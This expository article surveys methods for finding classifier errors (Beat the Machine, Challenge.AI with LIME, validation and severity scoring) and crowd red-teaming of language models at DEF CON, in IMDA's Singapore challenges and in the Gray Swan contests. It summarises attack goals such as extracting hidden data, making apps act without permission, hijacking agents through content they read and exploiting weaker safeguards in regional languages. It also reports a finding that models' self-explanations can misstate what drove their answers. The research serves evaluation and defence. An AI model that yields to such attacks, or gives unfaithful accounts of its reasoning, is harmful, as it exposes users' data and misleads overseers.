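A second tabby by a cage adds almost nothing to this score, while an error in an unexplored region can add a lot. Their search picks the item expected to raise the score most. Across four collections, it scored 24% to 46% higher than the bandit and on average reached 61% of the score of a search given the location of every error in advance. The bandit was likely to score lower because it was not designed to maximise this score.

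In *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, Maurer and Bennette later ran the coverage search on 1,000 random samples from each of the same four collections. Simply checking the least confident items gave a higher coverage score than the search did every time, the opposite of what Bansal and Weld had found. Maurer and Bennette explain that errors raise the score if they lie near confident answers, even if the model wasn't confident about the errors themselves.

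Maurer and Bennette also questioned the 65% threshold. A model that reports 70% confidence should be wrong 30% of the time, so finding 30 errors in 100 such answers only confirms that the model's confidence was accurate. They therefore divided the number of errors found by the number expected from the model's confidence. A ratio of one means the search did no better than chance.

Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, applied this ratio to three image classifiers, after adjusting their confidence scores to be as accurate as possible on a separate set of images. For two classifiers, both the bandit and the coverage search had ratios of about one. For the third, the ratio was nearly two, but random checking did about as well because the model was generally overconfident. Bennette and colleagues had more success searching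 for pictures on which a smaller change to the pixels than usual for the model's level of confidence flips its answer. After 20 checks on the cats and dogs, this search had found about four times as many errors as the confidence scores implied, although the ratio fell as the search went on.

This criticism applies less to Beat the Machine. The filter was 100% confident when it made a quarter of the errors that testers found. A filter that is 100% confident should never be wrong, so expected errors can't explain them.

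### Asking people to contradict a model's rules

An algorithm that selects examples from a collection can't find errors on examples outside it. In an interview with the NYU Center for Data Science about the 2015 journal version of Beat the Machine, Ipeirotis said that machines implicitly assume a "closed world" of the data at hand, while people are better at thinking of examples that might be missing. He was then working on a system for detecting misconduct at financial institutions, and had asked financial analysts to think up kinds of misconduct that nobody had yet caught.

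*Contradict the Machine* (Vandenhof and Law, 2019) combined this kind of invention with algorithmic guidance. A program first approximates the model's confident answers with short rules, for example that a film review is positive if it contains "best" but not "bad". A worker then sees a review that fits the rule. If the review is actually negative, the model has made a confident error and the worker reports it. If the review is positive, the worker tries to rewrite it to be negative while still fitting the rule, as in "The best part was the closing credits". A bandit algorithm chooses which rule to show next.

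They tested this on film reviews, food reviews, and spam and genuine text messages. With a fixed cost subtracted for each worker action, the method scored 67.5%, 32.1% and 68.5% higher than Lakkaraju and colleagues' search. Both the errors that workers recognised and those they wrote contributed substantially. The rules helped a lot except on the film reviews, where they described the model poorly. The bandit algorithm mattered much less, since choosing rules at random worked about as well.

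The classifiers in these tests relied only on which words a message contained, so short rules could describe them fairly well and they could easily misclassify a sarcastic sentence. Such rules would probably be a worse guide to a modern language model. An invented review also shows only that an error is possible, while errors that an algorithm finds in real reviews come with some evidence that people write such things.

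Once someone has found a few errors, a language model can help write more examples like them. Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024), in *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, showed people and GPT-3.5 confident errors by smaller text classifiers, and asked them to suggest what had caused an error and write new examples to match. Retraining the classifiers on the people's examples reduced confident errors by 15.8% on average. Retraining on GPT-3.5's examples reduced them by 22.4%, at less than a tenth of the cost. People did better on some tasks that were more familiar to them. Lippmann and colleagues supplied the first errors, so the experiment doesn't show whether people or GPT-3.5 would have been better at finding them.

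### Google's image challenge

In 2021 Google ran a public contest called CATS4ML, short for Crowdsourcing Adverse Test Sets for Machine Learning. *CATS4ML* (2021), the organisers' slides, describes a pool of 1.3 million photographs from Open Images, a public collection labelled mostly by a model. Participants looked for photographs on which models would get one of about two dozen labels wrong, such as "muffin" or "lipstick". They scored a point when human raters disagreed with the machine. Aroyo and Paritosh wanted undoctored photographs because these better reflect how a model fails in everyday use. Participants learned their scores only when the leaderboard updated, a delay like the one Attenberg and colleagues had removed from their game.

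*Is a picture of a bird a bird?* (Parrish, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Only ten people took part, but they submitted more than 14,000 photo-label pairs. Removing invalid entries and duplicates left 10,668, about a quarter of them for "bird". The researchers asked paid raters in the United States, Canada and India whether each label was right, and ran six of Google's image classifiers on the photographs.

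Parrish and colleagues scored the classifiers only on pairs where at least two-thirds of the raters agreed on an answer, which excluded 38.5% of the pairs. Of the 6,564 that remained, 72.8% fooled at least one classifier and 710 fooled all six. Those are about 45% and 7% of all 10,668 pairs, so the contest's success rate depends heavily on the definition of a failure. The researchers counted every wrong answer, whatever the classifier's confidence, so these figures don't measure how many of the errors were unknown unknowns.

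The raters also helped explain the errors. For the 710 hardest pairs, they most often blamed a visual resemblance (55% of pairs), as when a classifier mistakes a bat for a bird, followed by an unusual depiction of the object (33%) and a misleading background (30%). Raters could give more than one reason.

The ambiguous pairs are a problem for any game that pays for errors. For one drawing of a bird, 92% of American raters said that the label "bird" applied, while 86% of Indian raters were unsure. The form of the question may matter too. A second group of raters judged 8,326 of the more contentious pairs, but said whether a classifier's answer was correct instead of whether the label applied. The combined verdict changed for 35.8% of these pairs, mostly from clear to ambiguous or the reverse. Beat the Machine paid testers according to the validators' verdicts and assumed that nobody would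 dispute the right answer for a page. People probably disagree about hate speech at least as much as they do about birds, so some of the errors that testers found may have been reasonable answers by the filter.

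## A complete testing pipeline, step by step

Beat the Machine and Google's contest mainly collected errors. Developers must still work out what the errors have in common and what to look for next. Fu and colleagues built their 2018 system, Challenge.AI, to cover that work too. They tried it on a sentiment classifier that labels single sentences as positive, negative or neutral and gives a probability for each label it assigns.

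A sentence from the testers' instructions can illustrate all four parts of the system. It begins "Although he was having lots of bad luck" and ends "he was still positive with his life". Validators judged it positive, but the classifier labeled it neutral.

### Choosing what to look for

Before any testers started, Fu and colleagues needed to know which kinds of error to ask for. They ran the classifier on 12,284 labelled tweets and put 200 of its mistakes in a spreadsheet, with an empty column for naming patterns. They had already interviewed five developers about testing: the engineer who built the classifier, a product manager and three research scientists. These developers worked through the spreadsheet in sessions of about 40 minutes. The product manager noticed that the classifier had marked a tweet praising an online school as negative, and guessed that it had failed to recognize the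 phrase "shout out". One of the scientists asked whether any of the tweets contained words of opposite sentiment, as in "I am happy, but...".

This produced two categories. "Subtle sentiment cues" was for sentences that only hint at a positive or negative sentiment. "Mixed sentiment" was for sentences with both positive and negative words, like the one about bad luck. The researchers added three more for sorting the results: questions, others, and sentences whose category the validators couldn't agree on.

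Reading errors is tiring, and each developer got through only about a dozen of the 200, so the categories rest on a small sample. This matters because testers tend to look where they are told to. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, then ran simulations that varied only the instructions given to an AI tester. The success rate changed, and they concluded that instructions limit which harms a test can find. If the classifier had a weakness outside the two requested categories, Challenge.AI's testers would have found it only by accident.

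### Generation

A tester sees the instructions, a few example errors and a text box. She types a sentence of at least five words and presses "Submit". The classifier's label and probability then appear. If she thinks the label is wrong, she clicks "I win" and gives the right one. Otherwise, she can try again or stop. A tester who typed the bad-luck sentence would see "neutral", click "I win" and mark the sentence as positive.

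Fu and colleagues gave some testers two aids. The first was a sentence the classifier had previously got wrong, already in the text box for the tester to edit. Given the bad-luck sentence, for example, she might change "luck" to "weather" and see whether the classifier still labelled it neutral. The second was highlighting that showed, after each attempt, which words had pushed the classifier towards positive (green), negative (red) or neutral (yellow).

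In one example, a tester writes that crowdsourcing is an "excellent" approach, and the classifier correctly labels the sentence positive. The highlighting shows that "excellent" influenced the label most, so she changes it to "effective", and the label switches to neutral. In another example, the classifier mislabels a sarcastic "very good job" about a 30-minute wait for a cup of tea as positive. The tester sees that "very good" was responsible and swaps in "excellent" or "impressive" to get more errors of the same kind.

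In the crowdsourcing example, the tester caused the model's error by making the sentence milder, but many people would also call the milder version neutral. Highlighting that shows testers which word to weaken may therefore lead them to write sentences with no clear answer.

### How the highlighting works

The highlighting comes from LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed to explain one prediction of any classifier without looking inside it. For a sentence, it works like this:

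1. Make many copies of the sentence, each with some words deleted at random.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability it gives to the label in question.
3. Give each copy a closeness score, which is higher the more it resembles the original.
4. Find a weight for each word so that adding up the weights of the words in a copy comes close to the classifier's probability for that copy. Only a handful of words may have a weight.

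The weights in the last step are the ones that minimise

sum over all copies of (closeness) × (classifier's probability − total of the word weights)²

Suppose the classifier gives the bad-luck sentence a 5% chance of being positive, but gives copies without "bad" about 40%. LIME would then give "bad" a large negative weight, and the tester would see the word in red.

Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME to help people decide whether to trust a model or one of its predictions, and it can expose problems that a test score doesn't show. Their classifier distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

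LIME's weakness is that it gives each word a single weight, whatever the other words are. In the bad-luck sentence, "although" marks the bad luck as less important, and a sum of separate weights can't express that. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful explanation of this kind if the classifier behaves in a complicated way even on sentences very close to the original. So LIME was probably least reliable on mixed sentiment, one of the two categories the testers were asked to produce.

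Because the deletions are random, LIME can also highlight different words when run twice on the same sentence. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) lists this instability among LIME's four main problems. LIME is still popular, partly because it is fast and works with any model, according to *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026). Even accurate highlighting can mislead people about how much a coloured word mattered, as *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) points out. One developer whom Fu and colleagues interviewed was puzzled by "I can run longer now", which the classifier had labelled negative. LIME had marked "can" as positive, "longer" as neutral and nothing as negative.

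### Validation

Testers who earn a bonus for errors shouldn't decide what counts as an error. Fu and colleagues sent every sentence marked "I win" to at least five other workers and paid them 1.6 cents per judgment. These validators said whether the sentence was in English and made sense, then chose its sentiment. Hidden test questions caught careless validators. The most common label became the correct answer.

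Suppose three validators call the bad-luck sentence positive and two call it neutral. The correct label is then "positive", and the classifier's answer counts as a validated failure. If one of the three had chosen "neutral" instead, the classifier would have been right and the tester would have lost her bonus.

A majority vote works because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. If each validator independently picks the right label 80% of the time, at least three out of five will be right for 94% of sentences. If each is right only 60% of the time, the figure drops to 68%. The calculation assumes that a right label exists and that validators don't all get the same sentences wrong.

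Five validators may be enough to choose a label but too few to measure how divided people are. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) simulated thousands of ways to split a budget between items and raters per item, using data on subjective questions such as whether a comment is toxic. Adding items helped more than adding raters when checking whether a model agrees with the majority, but capturing the range of opinion often required more than ten raters per item.

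The labels validators can choose from matter as well. Fu and colleagues asked testers for sentences with mixed sentiment but had validators sort them into positive, negative and neutral. *DynaSent* (Potts, Wu and colleagues, 2020) ran a similar but much larger test of a sentiment classifier, also with five validators per sentence, and added "mixed" as an option. Sentences on which no label got three votes were grouped separately. Of the 18,535 tester-written sentences in the training set, 18% were labeled mixed and another 12% had no majority. Testers often tried to fool the classifier with mixed sentences, which it had no label for.

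Potts and colleagues also had validators relabel a well-known collection of sentences from film reviews. Fewer than a fifth of the sentences originally labeled neutral kept that label. The rest were positive, negative, mixed or disputed. A classifier trained on data like this could learn to call sentences neutral when they are both positive and negative. Its answer on the bad-luck sentence might then reflect that use of "neutral", and the developer would need to fix the labels before the classifier.

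### Categorisation

The validators also recorded each sentence's category on their form. The bad-luck sentence goes under mixed sentiment, one of the requested categories, so its writer would earn the larger bonus.

Testers were not very good at producing the kinds of errors requested. Fu and colleagues ended up with 183 validated failures, of which 44 involved mixed sentiment and 23 involved subtle cues. The other 116, nearly two-thirds, fell outside both categories. Testers wrote 555 sentences, or about eight for each failure of a requested kind. A developer who wants 100 examples of a particular weakness should plan for many more attempts than the overall success rate suggests.

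### Analysis

Developers don't have time to read every failure, so Fu and colleagues gave each one a severity score:

severity = ½ × (share of validators who chose the majority label) + ½ × (model's confidence in its answer)

If three of the five validators called the bad-luck sentence positive and the classifier was 0.9 confident that it was neutral, the severity would be ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.9 = 0.75. Severity is highest when people find the answer obvious and the model is sure of the wrong one. One of the scientists had said in her interview that she didn't think a model's mistake was severe if the sentence was ambiguous to people.

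Averaging the two numbers can give very different errors the same score. If all five validators agreed and the classifier was only 0.5 confident, the severity would also be 0.75. That error is a known unknown with an obvious answer, and the developer could have found it without a crowd. The bad-luck sentence is closer to an unknown unknown, but people can hardly agree on it. Each validator's vote also shifts the score by 0.1.

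A larger problem is that the formula ignores harm. The product manager explained that calling a negative sentence positive makes people think the model "sucks", but that they can forgive it for calling a positive sentence neutral if the sentence is ambiguous. The formula accounts for ambiguity but not for which labels the model confused. If all five validators agreed that the bad-luck sentence was positive, its severity would rise to 0.95. A furious complaint that the classifier labels positive with 0.7 confidence, and that four of five validators call negative, has a severity of 0.75, although a company using the classifier to find unhappy customers would care much more about the complaint.

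The other number on the developers' screen was called "robustness":

robustness = validated failures in the requested category ÷ all validated failures

Fu and colleagues explain that a high robustness score means testers had more success at producing errors in that category, so it would be a sign of weakness in the model, although the name suggests the opposite. Even read this way, the score can mislead, because it leaves out the attempts that didn't fool the model. Suppose testers write 100 sentences for each of two categories. For questions, ten sentences fool the classifier and eight of those are really questions, which gives a robustness of 80%. For sarcasm, 50 fool it and 25 are really sarcastic, which gives 50%. The classifier is worse at sarcasm, with 25 failures to eight, but sarcasm has the lower score. Dividing by all attempts, instead of only those that fooled the classifier,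 would avoid the problem.

The screen also had a bar chart of errors by category and severity, a word cloud of the terms LIME had picked out, and a searchable table of the sentences. A developer who saw a new pattern could enter it as a category, which would then appear in the instructions for the next group of testers.

### Whether the aids helped

Fu and colleagues compared testers who had both aids with testers who had neither. They recorded every sentence that testers submitted to the classifier, which makes their success rates easier to interpret than those from Beat the Machine, where abandoned attempts went uncounted. The 112 testers wrote 555 sentences and produced 183 validated failures, a success rate of 33%. (Elsewhere the paper describes all 555 sentences as having failed the model, which its own table contradicts.)

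Testers with the aids averaged 56.4 seconds per sentence and those without averaged 65.4, a saving of about 14% that was only just statistically significant. The average tester's success rate was almost the same in the two groups, at 38.2% and 37.7%. This is a little surprising, since the testers with aids started from a sentence that had already fooled the classifier and could see which words to change. Fu and colleagues suggest that the colours were unfamiliar and that a randomly chosen past error wasn't much help.

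The totals look different. One group of 66 testers got 75 failures from 262 sentences (29%), while the other group of 46 got 108 from 293 (37%). An average over testers counts someone who wrote one sentence as much as someone who wrote 20, while the totals give more weight to testers who wrote more. A few prolific people could easily account for the gap, so we can't conclude much from either comparison about whether the aids make failures easier to find.

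The experiment also can't show which aid saved the time, because every tester had either both or neither. Fu and colleagues credit the explanations in their conclusion, but they also say that editing a sentence may be quicker than writing one. Separating the effects would take two more groups, one with only the highlighting and one with only the past error.

In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) later tested 20 versions of a task, varying the workers' aids one at a time. Workers read a passage from Wikipedia and wrote questions that a question-answering model would get wrong, and three validators checked each question. In some versions, a second model suggested questions that the worker could use, edit or ignore.

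| Aid | Median time per question | Share of questions that were validated failures | Median time per validated failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 seconds | 1.9% | 81 minutes |
| Suggested questions, most natural first | 54 seconds | 3.1% | 41 minutes |
| Suggested questions, hardest for the model first | 64 seconds | 6.3% | 21 minutes |
| Hardest questions first, plus suggested answers | 44 seconds | 9.5% | 11 minutes |

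Suggested answers raised the success rate and saved time on each question, while hard suggestions only raised the success rate. So a good starting point can help a great deal, at least when someone chooses it for difficulty. But part of the gain comes from the model that wrote the suggestions, since a worker who approves a suggestion that already fools the target hasn't found the failure herself.

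Starting points also affect what testers write. In small pilot rounds, Potts and colleagues had some testers edit a sentence from a real Yelp review and others write from scratch. The edited sentences were longer, used a richer vocabulary and looked more natural. Testers who wrote from scratch kept reusing tricks, with dozens of sentences following the pattern "They said it would be great, but they were wrong". Potts and colleagues dropped writing from scratch after the pilot. Challenge.AI gave testers past errors as starting sentences instead of ordinary reviews, which may have drawn the testers back towards weaknesses that the developers already knew about.

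### What the testers earned

Fu and colleagues paid each tester one cent for taking part, five cents for each validated failure and another five if the failure was in the requested category. They call the bonus "slightly generous". By their figures, the total comes to:

- 112 testers × $0.01 = $1.12
- 183 validated failures × $0.05 = $9.15
- 67 failures in a requested category × $0.05 = $3.35

In total, the testers earned $13.62 for 555 sentences, two-thirds of which paid nothing. At about a minute per sentence, they worked for a little over nine hours and averaged roughly $1.50 an hour, about a fifth of the US federal minimum wage of $7.25.

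Checking the sentences cost more than collecting them. Each sentence received five judgments at 1.6 cents apiece, or eight cents in total. That came to $14.64 for the 183 failures that validators confirmed, and the researchers also paid for judgments on any sentences that validators rejected. A crowd-test budget that covers only the testers will be far too small.

### What the developers learned

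Fu and colleagues then showed the results to the same five developers for about 45 minutes each. The engineer read the severe errors under mixed sentiment and decided that some weren't mixed. He said that a speaker who uses "but" wants to emphasise what comes after it, so the sentiment is reversed. By the same reasoning, the bad-luck sentence isn't mixed either, because "although" puts the emphasis on the second half. He searched for "however", found no examples, and said he would like to test the classifier on sentences with "but", "however" and "although".

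This is how the pipeline should work. Five people reading tweets came up with a broad category, testers filled it with examples, and the examples led the engineer to a narrower category that he could give to the next testers. But Fu and colleagues don't report a second round or any attempt to repair the classifier, so whether it struggled with reversed sentences remained a guess.

One scientist noticed that most of the errors on questions were severe, and suggested adding an input to the classifier that marks whether a sentence is a question. Another saw that the largest word in the word cloud was "I", which shouldn't carry any sentiment, and looked into the other pronouns. "She" mostly pushed the classifier towards neutral. "He" appeared in eight sentences, four of them negative, and seemed to push the classifier towards negative. The scientist guessed that the classifier treated "he" as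 a negative word and wanted to check whether the training data used the two pronouns evenly.

Checking the training data was sensible, but the pattern is very weak evidence. Four sentences out of eight could easily be chance, and LIME's word weights are unreliable. The testers' instructions also included at least two example errors about a "he", one of them the bad-luck sentence, so testers who imitated them may have copied the pronoun. A quick test would be to swap "he" and "she" in a few hundred ordinary sentences and count how often the label changes.

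The product manager had a similar suspicion about "Trump" and found two errors containing the name. She couldn't tell whether the classifier was biased, because she was "only looking at the errors". The two errors might be nearly all the sentences that mention Trump, or fewer than 1% of them. Fu and colleagues concluded that a system like theirs should also show developers the sentences that the model gets right.

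She also asked for a box where she could type a sentence and test the classifier immediately, since waiting for a crowd to write, check and sort sentences took too long. For specific words like "Trump", Fu and colleagues thought searching existing text might be cheaper than paying people to write new sentences. They also wanted software to help group the errors.

### Chatbots and agents

Developers can still use much of this workflow for today's chatbots and agents. They can record every attempt, have someone other than the tester check it, and use the patterns they find to write the next round's instructions. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, divides the checking much as Challenge.AI does but starts with software. Two AI judges label each prompt as safe or unsafe, and a person settles any disagreements. A reviewer then confirms that the prompt could lead to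 a harmful reply, and another checks its category.

Language models can now also do the grouping that Fu and colleagues wanted help with. In *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025), a model describes each failure in a sentence or two, then sorts the descriptions into types and counts how many fall into each. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) uses a model to sort errors by the missing skill, with a separate category for errors too unclear to explain. For an agent, each item to sort is a whole series of actions. If a household robot fails to put an egg in a pan, it may have misidentified the pan, planned the steps in the wrong order or dropped the egg. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) therefore groups entire failed episodes by whether the problem was in perception, planning, control or the surroundings.

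Word highlighting is harder to adapt. LIME explains a single number, such as the probability of "positive", but a chatbot's reply of several paragraphs has no such number. LIME's simple stand-in formula also imitates very large models poorly, according to the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025). A tester could ask the chatbot why it gave an answer, but Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) found in *Walk the Talk?* that such explanations can misstate what influenced the answer. Some explanations hid the effect of a social bias, which a tester would want to find. The severity formula is also hard to adapt, since half of it depends on the model's confidence in a single answer.

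The other half depends on validators agreeing about the right label, and many questions about a chatbot's behaviour don't have one. Practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) often found it hard to decide whether a reply was harmful. Disagreement is common even on narrower questions. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) looked at ratings of 400 short notes in which programmers describe a change to their code. On nearly half the notes, the six raters' scores were at least two points apart on a scale from 0 to 4, a disagreement that a single combined label would hide.

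A vote can also hide each person's own doubt. A three-to-two vote on the bad-luck sentence might mean that people disagree, or that all five thought either label would do and picked one because the form required it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studied how these forced choices affect which AI judge gets chosen. On one set of comments, the judge that best matched people's forced choices about toxicity did 30% worse than another judge once the scoring allowed for people who found more than one answer reasonable. The paper recommends letting validators tick every answer that could apply, or adding a "maybe" option with clear instructions for when to use it.

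Some developers collect too few judgments to see any disagreement. *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (2026) describes a check of 12,980 records from a retail chatbot. Four people rated qualities such as helpfulness, truthfulness and tone, but only one person rated each record. In the severity formula, a lone validator always agrees with the majority, so human agreement would be 100% for every error.

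More validators won't help if most of them lack the knowledge to recognise a failure. For *DisaBench* (2026), red-teaming practitioners worked with more than 100 people with disabilities to identify harmful replies from AI models. Some harms, such as replies that got worse after the user mentioned a disability, were hard to recognise without knowledge of that disability. If one validator in five has that knowledge and the other four see nothing wrong, a majority vote will record the reply as acceptable.

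## Recruiting and rewarding testers

Testers need specialist knowledge as much as validators do, because they can only report failures they recognise. A developer who recruits only English-speaking programmers will mostly hear about the failures that group notices. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) points out that most testing is in English, and that most company employees who test models know little about linguistics, culture, history, law or ethics. Microsoft has set up an External Red Team Alliance with universities, researchers and regional experts. In *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, Siva Kumar (2026) describes the alliance as a way to identify emerging risks.

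The main choices of tester are paid online workers, members of the public, people who know a language or subject well, and skilled competitors. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, testers ranged from crowdworkers and lay people to licensed professionals, and they had between thirty minutes and two weeks.

Beat the Machine and Challenge.AI both used paid online workers. These workers cost little and do well when any careful reader can tell a right answer from a wrong one, as when judging the sentiment of a sentence. They are less useful when spotting a failure takes background knowledge. For example, someone who has never heard of a law is unlikely to notice that a chatbot has misstated it.

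### The public at DEF CON

The best-known attempt to use a broad crowd took place in 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Visitors sat down for 50 minutes and chose from 21 challenges, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. They tested eight language models without knowing which company had made which. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, give these totals:

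| Measure | Count |
|---|---|
| People | 2,244 |
| Conversations | 17,469 |
| Submissions | 6,384 |
| Accepted submissions | 2,702 |

The slides give an acceptance rate of 45.39%, but 2,702 out of 6,384 is 42.3%. If every conversation counts as an attempt, the success rate was about 15%.

Some testers' backgrounds helped them find failures that most visitors would have missed. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* describes how Carlos Moreno, who helps lead an arts nonprofit in Tulsa, asked a model about William H. Murray, a major figure in Oklahoma's early history. The answer praised Murray's supposed support for Native Americans and left out his role in passing Jim Crow laws. Andreas Haupt, a doctoral student from a German-speaking background, found that models were more likely to state false information confidently in German than in English.

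Hacking experience helped less than one might expect. A security researcher who had spent 20 years in hacking competitions told CyberScoop that he had struggled, while an 11-year-old got a model to give directions to a volcano that doesn't exist.

Testers favoured some challenges over others. The most popular, getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number, drew 2,350 conversations. Only 414 conversations tried to find harmful differences between languages, and 191 tried to find replies that treated majority and minority groups inconsistently. The organisers rated the language challenge as expert level, and anyone who spoke only English would have found it hard to attempt. With 50 minutes and a public scoreboard, people also had good reason to choose something quick. ITPro Today's *Hackers competed to uncover AI chatbots' weaknesses. Here's what they found* reports that judges accepted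 76% of submissions on faulty maths, compared with 45% on legal misinformation. An organiser who wants every task tested thoroughly will have to assign testers to some of them.

Visitors to a hacker convention aren't a cross-section of the public either, although SeedAI, one of the organisers, flew in 220 students from 18 states. The results were also of limited use to any one developer. The organisers explain in their summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), that the published conversations don't identify the company behind each model. Some of the models had little safety training, while others had extra layers of protection.

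### Language and subject experts

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) took a more selective approach in 2024, when it tested four models for cultural stereotypes. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes workshops where testers from nine Asian countries decided what to look for. They started from categories such as gender, religion and age, taken from a test designed for the United States. The Indian testers put caste first, though it wasn't on the list. The Vietnamese testers pointed out that age bias in their country tends to favour older people, the reverse of the usual Western pattern.

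The challenge had two rounds. In the first, 54 experts in subjects such as linguistics and sociology met in Singapore. In the second, 308 people took part online over 12 days.

| | Experts in Singapore | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 2,209 | 3,104 |
| Accepted | 1,335 (60%) | 1,887 (61%) |
| Accepted per person | 25 | 6 |

The online participants were just as good as the experts at judging whether they had found a stereotype, but each expert found about four times as many. Expertise may not explain the difference, because the experts had also travelled to Singapore and set aside half a day for testing, while online participants could log in for a few minutes and leave. The totals also don't show whether the experts found different stereotypes, which would be the main reason to recruit them.

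IMDA's January 2026 challenge is more informative about language, because the same people attempted the same tasks in two languages. According to IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), institutes in 14 countries nominated people who were proficient in English and a language of their own country. IMDA counts over 80 testers, although the report's acknowledgements list only 68. Testers had 90 minutes in each language to get protected data out of seven simulated apps or make the apps act without permission. IMDA classified the attempts by the weakness they targeted and calculated a success rate for each weakness.

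| Weakness | Success rate in English | Success rate in regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to recognise what a request is for in some languages | 48% | 59% |
| Processing small pieces of text inconsistently | 22% | 53% |
| Giving way to social or cultural cues | 38% | 26% |
| Putting a user's framing ahead of the app's own rules | 46% | 47% |

Success was higher in the regional languages for three of the four weaknesses, though one of those differences was only one percentage point. The large gap in the second row is the most worrying for a developer who tests only in English.

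Task order may account for part of it. IMDA's report lists the English half first. If the testers did the halves in that order, they reached the regional versions already knowing what had worked in English. An earlier summary, IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), mentions a tester who needed 1.09 hours and 58 techniques to get data from one app in English, but got it from the Khmer version immediately. The app may well have been much weaker in Khmer, but the tester may also have benefited from an hour of practice on the English version. Having half the testers start in English and half in the regional language would have helped separate the two effects.

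The apps also ran on two models, one from Google and one that AI Singapore had adapted from Google's Gemma family. IMDA assigned each country a model based on which languages the model officially supported, so a difference between, say, Khmer and Japanese may be partly due to the models. The same is true of a comparison with English if any country's English apps ran on the other model. IMDA also had software translate the tasks before the institutes reviewed them, and an awkward translation might have made an app's instructions less effective.

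The Vietnamese testers finished their easy tasks within 30 minutes, but had much less success when they tried the same approach on apps in other regional languages, such as Malay. This is some evidence that each language needs testers who speak it.

Testers can also be experts through their own experience. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, recruited 20 students and graduates of regional universities in South Korea, whom many people there regard as inferior to graduates of universities in Seoul. One tester, a private tutor, had heard that parents in some neighbourhoods hire only graduates of prestigious universities, and looked for the same prejudice in a chatbot. The testers had 45 minutes each and made 82 attempts in total, of which 52 succeeded, 14 were ambiguous and 16 failed.

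Kim and colleagues also cite earlier research in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. The choice of testers can therefore change the number of failures reported, even if everyone sees the same replies.

### Skilled competitors

A few people are much better than everyone else at making models misbehave. In March 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, and Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, opened a month-long contest against 22 models. Gray Swan (2025) reports that thousands of people made about 1.8 million attempts to get the models to misbehave in 44 specified ways, and that about 62,000 of those attempts succeeded.

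The top ten testers had 8,955 successes between them, about 14% of the total, counting each combination of model and behaviour once per person. The top five each had exactly 924 (44 × 21), so they had probably succeeded at every combination that counted, and speed decided their order. They might have pulled further ahead of the rest if the targets had been harder or there had been more of them.

The Singapore results were uneven too. Every tester in 2026 solved at least one task in each language, but only six solved all seven in both. A developer needs testers like these six to find out whether anyone can defeat a safeguard. But if a few testers produce a large share of the failures, the results will reflect their habits, and the developer may learn little about what thousands of other users would run into.

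There may also be fewer such people than before. In October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched the Arena, its contest website, with its largest competition so far. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes for hijacking agents through the content they read, the weakness that Dziemian and colleagues' contest had tested. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), the company's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said that the pool of people both able and willing to test the leading models had shrunk. The best tester on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne, but models have become harder to fool, and setting up a test of an agent takes more technical skill than talking to a chatbot.

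Fredrikson's evidence is mostly his own impression. The Arena's community, measured by participation in its chat channel, grew to about 15,000 and hasn't fallen, though he said it would have without a lot of work by the company. That figure doesn't show how many members could still beat a current model. Gray Swan also has a commercial interest, since it was launching beginners' challenges and training certificates at the time. Still, Fredrikson said an undergraduate without a technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience, so training may fix the shortage.

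### What each payment rule rewards

Testers look for whatever earns them money or points. Each common way of paying them gives them a reason to neglect something.

| Payment rule | What it rewards | What testers may neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly or per session | Time, including time spent on unlikely ideas | Difficult searches, since pay doesn't depend on results |
| Per validated failure | The number of failures | Hard targets and new kinds of failure |
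| First finder | Speed and untried targets | Failures that someone else has already reported |
| Rank | Outscoring other testers | Anything that earns no points, and helping rivals |
| Severity | Serious failures | Minor failures that affect many people |

Hourly pay is the simplest rule, and its weakness matters less if testers care about the subject. Kim and colleagues paid $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, regardless of what the tester found. Fourteen of the 20 testers still said 45 minutes of testing was too short.

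Paying testers per failure leads them to look for the easiest errors, as happened in Beat the Machine. In the UK AISI and Gray Swan contest, testers needed about 68 conversations for each success against the most robust model, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and about 15 against the least robust, a version of Llama 3.3. At the same price per failure, a conversation with the Llama model would have earned testers more than four times as much on average. But the leaderboard counted each combination of model and behaviour only once, so the leaders had to take on the hard models as well. The Claude model received 110,089 conversations and the Llama model 76,228, partly because each success against the Claude model took more tries.

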